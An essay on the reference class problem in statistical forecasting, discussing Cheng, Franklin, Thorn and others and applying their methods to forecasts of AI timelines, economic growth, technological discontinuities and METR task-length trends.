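In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as model selection, which means choosing how complicated a formula to fit to data. In his example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their ordinary risk is low. The company will point out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. If the class has to match her on everything known about her, it contains only her.

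Cheng compares a very narrow class to a curve that passes through every data point, noise included, and a very broad one to a straight line fitted to points that clearly lie along a curve. Statisticians have criteria for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng thinks a court can use them to compare reference classes.

Under the best-known criterion, due to Hirotugu Akaike, an extra estimated quantity is justified only if it raises the logarithm of the probability of the observed data by more than one. Suppose 50 of 200 people develop a disease, including 8 of the 20 who share some feature with the plaintiff. Giving those 20 their own rate raises the logarithm by 1.2, so the criterion selects the narrow class and a risk of 40%. If only 7 of the 20 had developed the disease, with the total still at 50, the gain would be 0.6, and the criterion would select the broad class and a risk of 25%.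 One patient therefore changes the estimate by 15 percentage points. Any rule that selects a single class is open to such jumps, which averaging the two estimates avoids.

Cheng claims to have solved the problem only for courts. Nobody knows how to find the best of all possible classes, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better. A forecaster working alone has to do more than compare two proposed classes, because the better one can still be poor.

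Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, argued that a forecaster should first find the relevant features, meaning those that are correlated with the outcome and add something the other features don't already provide. The ideal class is all the cases that share every relevant feature with the target. For example, a US court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. The relevant class was Nigerian drug smugglers at New York's Kennedy Airport during the same period, and Shonubi's job as a toll collector was irrelevant.

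Franklin also disputes the usual explanation of why model selection works. Akaike's criterion penalises the number of parameters a model has to estimate, but Franklin argues that good prediction comes from smoothness, meaning that forecasts change little between similar cases. A smooth curve can have many parameters and still predict well. Statisticians produce such curves by averaging nearby data points, and usually set the amount of smoothing by cross-validation. Choosing a class is therefore again a matter of choosing how many neighbours to average.

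#### Two classes that overlap

Franklin's ideal class is often too small, or empty. He borrows an example in which Jones is a Texan philosopher, 99% of Texans are millionaires, and 1% of philosophers are. He calls the problem of combining the two figures unsolved when there is no data on Texan philosophers. Reichenbach thought a forecaster should then draw no conclusion and collect data on that group.

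Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that one can often draw a conclusion anyway. If the frequencies in the two classes are r and s, his formula for the probability is

rs/(rs + (1 − r)(1 − s))

Suppose 60% of the people in a building's south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of the people on its third floor do. The formula gives someone in both groups a 0.5 probability of owning a car, the same figure it gives Jones.

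These answers seem reasonable because the two figures offset each other. But the formula leaves out the frequency in the wider population. Suppose 10% of all residents own a car, and so do 10% of each group. Neither feature by itself is then evidence about car ownership, and the natural estimate is still 10%. The formula gives 1.2%, because it treats each low figure as separate evidence against owning a car.

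### Many forecasts or one

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes forecasting one individual's outcome from choosing a model that makes thousands of forecasts. In its example of the first problem, Alfred is at a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout, so the probability that he paid could be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a former Scout or a Canadian.

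The totals show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so one of them, Alfred, must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Forecasters rarely have counts that determine the answer this way, and without them they still have to choose between the classes.

When there are many forecasts, data can do more to resolve disagreements between models. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's risk of having to return. It picks out the patients for whom the second model gives a clearly higher risk than the first. In this group, the first model's forecasts average 20% and the second's 40%. Whatever share of the group returns, at least one model's average forecast must be off by 10 points or more. If 38% return, the hospital can raise the first model's forecasts for this group by 18 points, which reduces that model's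 squared error. It then looks for another group on which the models disagree and repeats the procedure. Each correction reduces the corrected model's squared error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

Roth and Tolbert prove that the procedure ends with two models that rarely disagree by much. In their example, the models' predictions are within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. This takes about 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors. Unlike in nearest-neighbour averaging, the number of data points needed doesn't depend on how many facts the hospital records about each patient.

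The result is about agreement, though, which doesn't require much knowledge. Two models that give every patient the hospital's average readmission rate agree perfectly, but they don't distinguish patients who will return from those who won't. Even after two good models have converged, data still can't establish the probability for one particular patient.

A forecast of when AI will be able to do all the work of a human researcher resembles Alfred's case. There will be only one outcome, so two forecasters who disagree can't check which of them is right on average. Forecasters who answer hundreds of short-term questions about AI are closer to the hospital's situation. Suppose one gives an average probability of 30% on a hundred such questions and another gives 50%. If the outcomes are independent and 40% of the events are expected to happen, the share that actually happen has a standard error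 of about 5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

But outcomes in AI tend to move together, since one unexpectedly capable model can cause many questions to resolve the same way. With a correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes, a hundred questions provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 12 points. Roth and Tolbert assume independent draws from one distribution, so their guarantee doesn't cover such questions. Even if one class clearly forecasts next year's questions better, it might not be the better guide to the distant event, since the errors could have different causes.

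### Does accuracy in the long run matter for a single forecast?

Every argument for accepting some bias to reduce variance appeals to average error. Someone making only one forecast about AI might object that she doesn't care about averages over cases she will never face. The philosopher John Pollock, whom Wallmann quotes, answered this objection by saying that "all cases are single cases". A person makes thousands of forecasts in a lifetime, each about something different, and will tend to be right if she reasons well in each.

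Jon Williamson, also a philosopher, prefers to guard against the worst case. Wallmann illustrates his approach with a trial in which the estimated frequency is 0.25 and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Williamson chooses the value in the interval closest to 0.5, which is 0.4. The table compares the expected squared errors of the two forecasts for one new case.

| True frequency | Forecast of 0.25 | Forecast of 0.40 |
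|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Williamson's forecast has a slightly smaller worst-case error, 0.24 instead of 0.26, but a larger error at the most likely frequency and a much larger one at the bottom of the interval. It also depends on the confidence level. A 99% interval from the same data would give a forecast of about 0.45.

The choice between these attitudes affects how much a forecaster should rely on a close case. In the earlier project example, the broad class had a typical bias of 4 months, and the best weight on the close project was 32%. If the bias could be as large as 8 months, a forecaster who wants to minimise the worst-case expected error has to plan for 8, which doubles the weight on the close project to 64%. A forecaster who plans for the worst case should therefore lean towards narrow classes when the main worry is that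 the broad class may be badly biased.

Pollock's answer works best when the forecasts in a lifetime matter about equally. A government that bases a major decision on one forecast about AI can't make up for a bad error with good forecasts about bridges. Variance still matters for that forecast, because the government doesn't know whether its one close precedent was lucky or unlucky. If it can put probabilities on the possible errors, it can calculate the expected loss for a single decision without imagining any repetitions, and can count large errors as heavily as it likes. The case for Williamson's caution is stronger when nobody can defend such probabilities.

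### Classes to which AI need not belong

The rules for choosing between a narrow and a broad class apply only when the target belongs to both. Roland, for example, is both an Austrian man and an Austrian man aged 32. Belonging to both makes the broad frequency a fair starting point. If a forecaster divides a class into parts, the size-weighted average of their frequencies equals the frequency of the whole class. The broad frequency will therefore be too high for some parts and too low for others, and these errors cancel across the class.

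That arithmetic doesn't apply when a forecaster compares AI with electricity, because electricity's effect on productivity isn't an average over a population that includes AI. The forecaster has to estimate directly how far the expected outcomes differ. The formulas for weighting a close case and a broad class still work, since they require only the size of that gap and AI doesn't have to belong to the class. However, they can't remove a difference from AI that the close case and the broad class share.

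A forecaster can define a class that includes both, such as technologies that transform the whole economy, but whether AI belongs to it may depend on the effects she wants to forecast. Thorn uses another example from Company B to rule out a similar move. Suppose a new class consists of the company's 25 NCOs and one soldier whose rank is unknown. At least 25 of its 26 members (96%) are NCOs, and the soldier certainly belongs to it. Nobody should conclude from this that he is probably an NCO, because his membership shows only that someone added him to the class.

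## Where forecasts of AI's arrival and effects sit on the tradeoff

Forecasters who compare AI with the past differ widely in how many cases they use. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) used two or three past accelerations of the world economy to forecast the next one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends and counts how often progress jumped far ahead of its earlier pace. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) drew on several reference classes to estimate when AI will match human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI with a few earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity.

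| Subject | Past cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the world economy after its next acceleration | Two or three accelerations | Output doubles every few weeks |
| Jumps of a century's progress or more in a technology | 38 trends | 32% of trends had one at some point |
| Arrival of AI that can do nearly all cognitive work | Several classes, plus the record of AI research since 1956 | About 8% by 2036 |
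| Spread of AI through the economy | A few general-purpose technologies | It takes decades |

These answers concern different quantities, so averaging them would make no sense. All four could be right, since AI could arrive late, improve without a jump, spread slowly for decades and then push the economy into much faster growth.

### Past accelerations of the world economy

Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He assumed that the economy passes through a few periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. One version of his model adds the modes together and needs four: hunting, farming, industry, and a mode between farming and industry that is hard to interpret. The other version blends each new mode gradually with the old one and needs only three. The two versions fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

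He then took the past speed-ups, including the one from animal brain growth to human population growth, as samples of the next one. The last column of the table adds a 95% range for the next doubling time, calculated the same way as the earlier range of a day to more than five years.

| Version of the model | Past speed-up factors | Next doubling time if a past factor recurs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
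| Four modes added together | About 150, 270, 15 and 4 | From 0.05 to 4 years | 3 hours to 475 years |
| Three modes blended | About 160, 240 and 150 | From 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3.5 days to 7 weeks |

Hanson preferred the blended version and called its estimate "remarkably precise". But the precision comes from three factors that happen to be close together, and it disappears if the industrial revolution counts as two steps instead of one. A forecaster can't determine which way of counting is right from the scatter among three cases.

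The blended version also did worse in Hanson's own test. He fitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the four-mode version and 22-fold from the blended version. For 2026, the blended version implies growth of nearly 6% a year and rising, whereas the world economy has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5% a year since 2000.

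Each case is also very noisy. The growth rate for hunters rests largely on two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC, from a separate study. For the farming era, Hanson used the same population series as the economist Michael Kremer. In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an old book, and concluded that most data on growth before modern times are extremely unreliable.

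It isn't clear that there are separate cases to count. Garfinkel tested the idea that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and found very little support for it. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. A commenter replied that continuous but erratic acceleration is a simpler explanation than three separate modes, and that the three modes fit the period since 1500 badly. If the commenter is right, forecasters have to extend one long curve instead of counting two or three accelerations.

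Curves of that kind have a poor record. The best-fitting one in Hanson's paper reached infinite output in 2004. A well-known paper from 1960 projected that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

Hanson's forecasts of timing have fared worse than his forecast of speed, which nobody can check yet. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he counted nine doublings of the economy in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. By that comparison, the next transition was already overdue. Brain size had doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and he estimated that if the industrial era also lasted 16 doublings, the transition would come in about 2075. At the growth rates since 2000, however, the six remaining doublings would take until roughly 2130 to 2150.

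He also guessed that ems offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. Since then, progress has come from training neural networks on large amounts of data, without copying any particular brain. This counts against that guess, but the growth forecast doesn't depend on it.

Hanson's main forecast will not be settled for a long time. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. In the May 2000 version of his growth paper, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the data "weakly suggests" one, which is about as much as two or three poorly measured cases can support.

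### Jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend.

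They found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The project's headline figure of ten is the number of events, not trends, and one event can affect several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for carrying both passengers and weapons.

With this many cases, chance error is fairly small. If the trends were independent, the 32% would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. The true standard error is somewhat higher because the trends come from only 21 areas, and several trends measure nearly the same thing, such as the tallest building and the tallest structure of any kind.

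Selection bias is a bigger problem, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped and in 2015 offered a bounty for suggestions. They therefore describe their result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. A larger collection assembled in the same way would have the same bias.

The result also depends on how one draws the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the steamship Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' size had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Counting large jumps from less clear trends raises the share of trends with a jump from 32% to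 39%, and including jumps of ten years or more raises it to 53%.

A forecaster also has to convert the frequency per trend into a frequency per year, because some of these trends go back centuries or millennia. On average, a trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 1% in any decade. The 32% per trend and the 1% per decade are both correct summaries of the same data, but only the 1% applies to a forecast for the next ten years.

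Measuring a jump by the years of progress it equals at the previous rate causes a further difficulty for AI. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, which put them thousands of years ahead of the trend. But if some measure of AI performance already doubled every year, a hundred years of progress would multiply it by about 10³⁰, and even a millionfold jump would count as only 20 years. Fast trends will therefore almost never have a large discontinuity by this definition, even if their effects on people are sudden.

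The project includes two areas of AI: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image recognition contest that AlexNet, an influential neural network, won in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years. These are the closest precedents in the collection, but the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet's.

Grace's descriptions of individual jumps are more useful for forecasting than the overall frequency of jumps. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years before one could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first nonstop flight added all of that gain to the ocean-crossing speed record at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered missile can cross an ocean only if it starts out at thousands of miles an hour. Grace points out that someone watching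 the speeds of rockets and planes could have forecast that jump.

Some measures of AI have the same structure. A company may be unable to remove people from a process until AI can do every step reliably, so the number of fully automated processes could jump even if AI improves steadily. A forecaster who knows about such a threshold should rely on cases that had one, even if there are only a few.

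### Several classes in one prior

*Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* introduces Davidson's work on when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). There he defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. Epoch AI's summary of the work contrasts this with methods that examine how AI works and what it still needs.

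Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to forecast from a run of failures. After n trials without a success, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed. If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20%. But the rule would also have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year.

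Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that have four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the start, and the number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The other two inputs are the start date and the definition of a trial. Davidson used common sense and reference classes of other developments to choose plausible inputs.

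With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of p, the chance of success within the next m trials after n failures is

m/(1/p − 1 + n + m)

The table applies this formula to the 16 years from 2021 to 2036. The probabilities in the first column are illustrations.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, ignoring past failures | Chance by 2036 after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
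| 1 in 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

This is another form of partial pooling. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 has the same influence as 300 imagined trials with one success. AI's own record adds only 64 real trials, so the imagined ones get more than four fifths of the weight. The smaller the first-trial probability, the less AI's own history matters and the more the answer depends on the other developments the forecaster chose for comparison.

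Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, but other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. He also tried counting researchers' working years or computation as trials, which makes the chance of success rise when more people or computers work on AI. The range reflects doubt about the inputs, and adding similar reference classes would narrow it only if those classes agreed.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2036, but updating it already gives an odd result. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, five more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. AI systems improved enormously over those years, often doing better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, but the formula counts each year as another failure. Versions based on computation respond better because they count more trials as spending grows. No version counts partial success, so the method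 is most useful to forecasters who know how long researchers have been trying but little about what they have achieved. There were few such forecasters in 2021, and there are even fewer now.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. Even when a technology improves quickly, organisations need time to find uses for it, change how people work and deal with the risks. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

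Electricity, computers and the internet resemble AI more than most inventions do, because people use them for so many purposes. But there are only three of them, so forecasts based on them have high variance. If delays follow a normal distribution, a 95% range for a fourth case extends about five standard deviations on either side of the average of the three. Even with a standard deviation of only five years, the range would span 50 years.

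Bias is also likely, because earlier technologies needed new equipment that AI can do without. A factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy motors and install wiring, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, for example by rewriting a company's old software. Both differences suggest AI will spread faster than electricity did, but some causes of delay remain. A hospital still has to establish that a system is safe, and its staff still have to agree to new ways of working.

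To forecast AI's effect on growth, a forecaster could instead rely on the economy's recent record. Growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady since about 1900, through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. A report published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out faster growth, given how much growth has sped up over the whole of history.

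Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of how likely growth is to change after 120 years without a change. If each year is a trial, the chance is about 8% in the next ten years and 50% in the next 120. So the recent record is a good reason to doubt that growth will change in any particular year, but gives little reason to think it never will. The rule also assumes that the coming years will resemble the past ones, which people who expect rapid change from AI deny.

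### How much weight the broad class gets

A constructed example shows how strongly a combined forecast depends on the weights. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that some measure of AI will make a large, clear jump. The 38 trends give a frequency of 12/38. She also has one close precedent, and it jumped. Some people treat human evolution as a precedent of this kind. If she counts the broad class as n cases, the combined probability is

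(1 + n × 12/38)/(1 + n)

The last column replaces the single close precedent with two that did not jump, chess and image recognition, as some forecasters might prefer.

| Cases the broad class counts as | One close precedent, which jumped | Two close precedents, neither of which jumped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 11% |
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 20 | 35% | 29% |

Changing the weight on the broad class moves the first forecast by 31 percentage points. Correcting the data makes much less difference. If only 10 of the 38 trends had jumped, the three figures in that column would be 63%, 39% and 30%. The choice of close precedent matters as much as the weight when the broad class has little weight, but much less when the class counts as 20 cases.

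AI Impacts sorted the trends by type, which gives some evidence about the right weight. Large jumps, including less clear ones, occurred in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 3 of 8 trends in technical features, such as the intensity of light, and 1 of 8 trends of various rarer types. None occurred in the 6 trends that measure how well a product does its job, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day.

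If every trend had the same chance of a jump, luck would produce differences this large only about one time in a hundred. The types therefore seem to differ, and the average over all of them is weak evidence about any one type. A standard calculation from these figures gives the broad class the weight of only about two cases, which would put the probability of a jump at 54% after one close precedent that jumped.

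This estimate of the weight is very uncertain. It comes from four groups, and many trends in the same group concern the same kind of object, which exaggerates the differences between groups. The forecaster also has to decide which group a measure of AI belongs to. The number of parameters in a model resembles the size of a ship, while the amount of useful work a model can do in a day resembles the output of a cotton gin. The first comparison suggests that jumps are common and the second that they are rare.

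### Averaging over several classes

A forecaster who relies on one reference class can choose it to fit a conclusion. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course, gives the example of an article on the 2016 US election that put Donald Trump in a class of candidates who are good with the media but could never be president. No such candidate had ever won, so the article started from 0% and raised his chance to 3% because he was doing well in the polls. Steinhardt recommends using the simplest classes available, adjusted only for obviously important facts such as age, or averaging over many ways of constructing the class.

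His own example is a November 2021 forecast of whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding terms that had already ended by the same point raised the figure to 92%. Death rates for men of Biden's age gave 85%. Any weighted average lies between 84% and 92%, so the weights hardly matter. The reference classes people propose for AI give answers much further apart.

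*Model Combination and Adjustment*, by Luke Muehlhauser, recommends weighting several reference classes by relevance, then adjusting the result for anything the forecaster knows about causes. In his example, someone chooses a restaurant based on reviews and a friend's advice, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. No weighting of the reviews accounts for the fruit, but someone who knows its effect can easily adjust for it.

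In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, shows how averaging reference classes fails when they measure the wrong thing. In 2020 he considered how to forecast Tesla's share price six months ahead. Over the previous year, the price had been between $200 and $1,000 on 90% of days, but it was now $1,800. Other carmakers' share prices were even less helpful. An average of these classes would have been far too low, whatever the weights.

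Manheim's solution was to start from a model. If share prices move at random from their current level, a forecaster can use past prices to estimate the size of future movements, but not the future price itself. Once a forecaster compares movements, the choice between Tesla's own history and that of similar companies matters much less. The jumps in technology raise the same issue, because before counting cases a forecaster has to decide whether to compare years of progress, percentage gains or something else. A good choice makes distant cases more alike, which reduces bias without discarding data.

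Averaging also fails when the classes all differ from the target in the same way, because adding classes then barely increases the effective number of cases. A commenter on Manheim's post advised giving less weight to classes that are strongly correlated with others, and to classes whose answers change greatly when their assumptions change slightly. Hanson's blended model is sensitive in this second way, so it deserves much less weight than its narrow range suggests.

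A less obvious failure can occur when forecasters use past results to set the weights. A comment on Muehlhauser's post describes research by Monteith and colleagues on Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. The method assumes that exactly one of the models is correct. Suppose one reference class implies that 20% of events will happen, another implies 60%, and the true figure is 40%. After 200 events, of which 80 happened, the method gives the second class about 110 times the weight of the first and forecasts nearly 60%. Equal weights would have given the correct 40%. Monteith and colleagues fixed the problem by weighting combinations of models instead of single models, which improved predictions in their tests.

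### AI that speeds up its own development

The forecasts differ most in how they treat the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Neither the past jumps nor Hanson's accelerations include such a case, but in IEEE Spectrum Hanson added a causal argument to his series. He argued that machines able to do most human mental work would make the economy grow faster, because a company can copy a machine much more quickly than a society can raise and educate a worker. The cost of the machines would also fall as fast as the cost of computing. He noted that this argument doesn't require the machines to become more intelligent. If they did, the next acceleration could be larger than the past ones suggest.

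Measurements of AI's contribution to research could show how large this difference is, but only if they measure the speed of research. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a laboratory's time, and AI now writes 90% of the code instantly. That saves 27% of the laboratory's time, but the other 73% of the work takes as long as before, so research goes at most 1.37 times as fast. If AI instantly did 90% of all the research, the laboratory would work ten times as fast. AI could therefore write the same share of the code in both cases, even though research speeds up far more in the second.

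The forecaster also has to account for any help that AI was already giving when the past data were collected. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast during the period used to fit a trend and makes it 1.37 times as fast now, the forecaster should speed up the trend by a factor of 1.37/1.1, or about 1.25. A measure that doubled every 12 months would then double every 9.6 months, if progress is proportional to the speed of research. Progress might speed up by less than this, because experiments need computers as well as researchers and new ideas may become harder to find.

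The commenter who disagreed with Garfinkel described how a similar speed-up might appear in the economy as a whole. Suppose the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. It would take three to seven years to grow from 1% of the economy to 10%, at which point it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and about ten a year or two later. World growth figures would barely change early in that period, so a forecaster who relied on them would see little reason to depart from the steady record since 1900. Tracking the automated part separately would reveal the coming acceleration, as comparing rockets with planes could have done before 1957.

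## Recent data or the whole record: fitting the trend in AI task length

Forecasts of how long a task AI models can complete can be checked every few months, while forecasts of AI's arrival can't be checked for years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the main record of these task lengths. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

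METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the length of each task. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if the curve gives an 80% chance at one hour and 20% at sixteen hours, the horizon is four hours. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and a model usually finishes a task of that length several times faster than a human would.

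To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date of each leading model and fits a straight line. If the line rises by three doublings a year, the doubling time is about 122 days. The doubling time depends on the *estimation window*, the period of past data the forecaster uses to fit the trend. The latest models are the closest precedents for the next one, but there are few of them. A window that starts in 2019 includes more models, but some, such as GPT-2, could barely write a coherent page.

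In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Data used | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The new suite shortened the two recent estimates by about a fifth, though the old and new suites share most of their tasks. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. The estimate from the whole record hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old values for the three earliest models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had already suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.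 According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported that suggestion.

### Keeping some data from before a break

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two trends in METR's data, with a break in 2024. One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who accepts that there was a break might discard all the data from before 2024. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove that discarding the pre-break data does not always give the smallest error, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. As with the extra cases in the project-duration example, adding the first few pre-break observations can reduce variance more than it increases squared bias.

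Discarding older data increases the variance of a trend more than that of an average. Halving the number of cases doubles the variance of an average, but fitting a line to only the most recent half of a set of evenly spaced points makes the variance of its slope about eight times as large, because the remaining points also cover only half as much time.

Suppose a leading model appears every three months, and its measured horizon scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. Horizons now double four times a year, but only the last four models lie on this faster trend. The table shows the squared error in the estimated growth rate, in (doublings per year)², for two possible earlier rates.

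| Models in the fit | Variance | Mean squared error if the earlier rate was 3 | Mean squared error if the earlier rate was 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 3.11 |

If growth rose from three doublings a year to four, adding two older models cuts the error by more than half, and fitting all sixteen works as well as fitting only the last four. If growth doubled, adding one older model still helps, but using the whole record is by far the worst choice. Once eight models lie on the new trend, the variance without any older ones is only 0.10, and a forecaster gains almost nothing by going back further.

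Pesaran and Timmermann give three conditions that favour keeping more old data: a small break, noise that increased after the break, and a short record since the break. METR's data meet the second condition. The top of the confidence interval is about four times the bottom for the original GPT-4, and about twelve times for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The first condition favours keeping less old data, because a change from about two doublings a year to four would be large. The record since 2024 is short, but it gets longer with each new model.

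In practice, the forecaster doesn't know when the break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, weighted equally or by each window's past accuracy. They expect this to work best when breaks are small. Averaging METR's three growth rates gives 2.9 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 125 days. All three windows include the recent models and only one includes the oldest, so the average gives older data less weight without discarding it.

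### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6

METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes. Seventy-three days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from 320 minutes with the three doubling times, from slowest growth to fastest, gives forecasts of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for the new model. METR measured about 12 hours, so all three forecasts were too low, and the one from the shortest window was closest.

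This is weak evidence for the short window, partly because the starting point is so uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Even the fastest trend predicts only 5 hours from the low end of that interval, while the slowest predicts nearly 16 from the high end. The result for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that contains all three forecasts (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

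By a rough calculation, the result should change a forecaster's mind only a little. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated and normal on a logarithmic scale, a result of 12 hours is only about 1.25 times as likely under the fastest trend as under the slowest. Some of the error probably cancels in the comparison, because METR tested both models on largely the same tasks. If the combined error is half as large, the ratio rises to about 2.5, which would move a forecaster from even odds between the two trends to 71% for the fastest. Individual models also fall above or below any trend, which lowers that figure.

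METR also changed its method between the two measurements, correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so the forecasts would have missed by more if both measurements had used the same method.

Three weeks before the release, Cotra forecast a median record horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she went higher because recent growth might be faster. On the task suite METR was then using, the trend since 2024 implied about 62 hours. Measured in doublings, her median was about one sixth of the way from the long-run trend to the recent one. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. This suggests she gave recent data too little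 weight, though a single surprising model isn't enough to determine the right weight.

### Models beyond the range of the tasks

METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next record-setting model, and added it to the chart on 8 May 2026. If each trend is extended from Opus 4.5, the trend since 2024 reaches 16 hours in mid-April, the trend since 2023 in mid-June, and the trend since 2019 in early October. Mythos Preview is therefore evidence against the trends fitted to the two longer windows, though the same doubt about the starting point applies.

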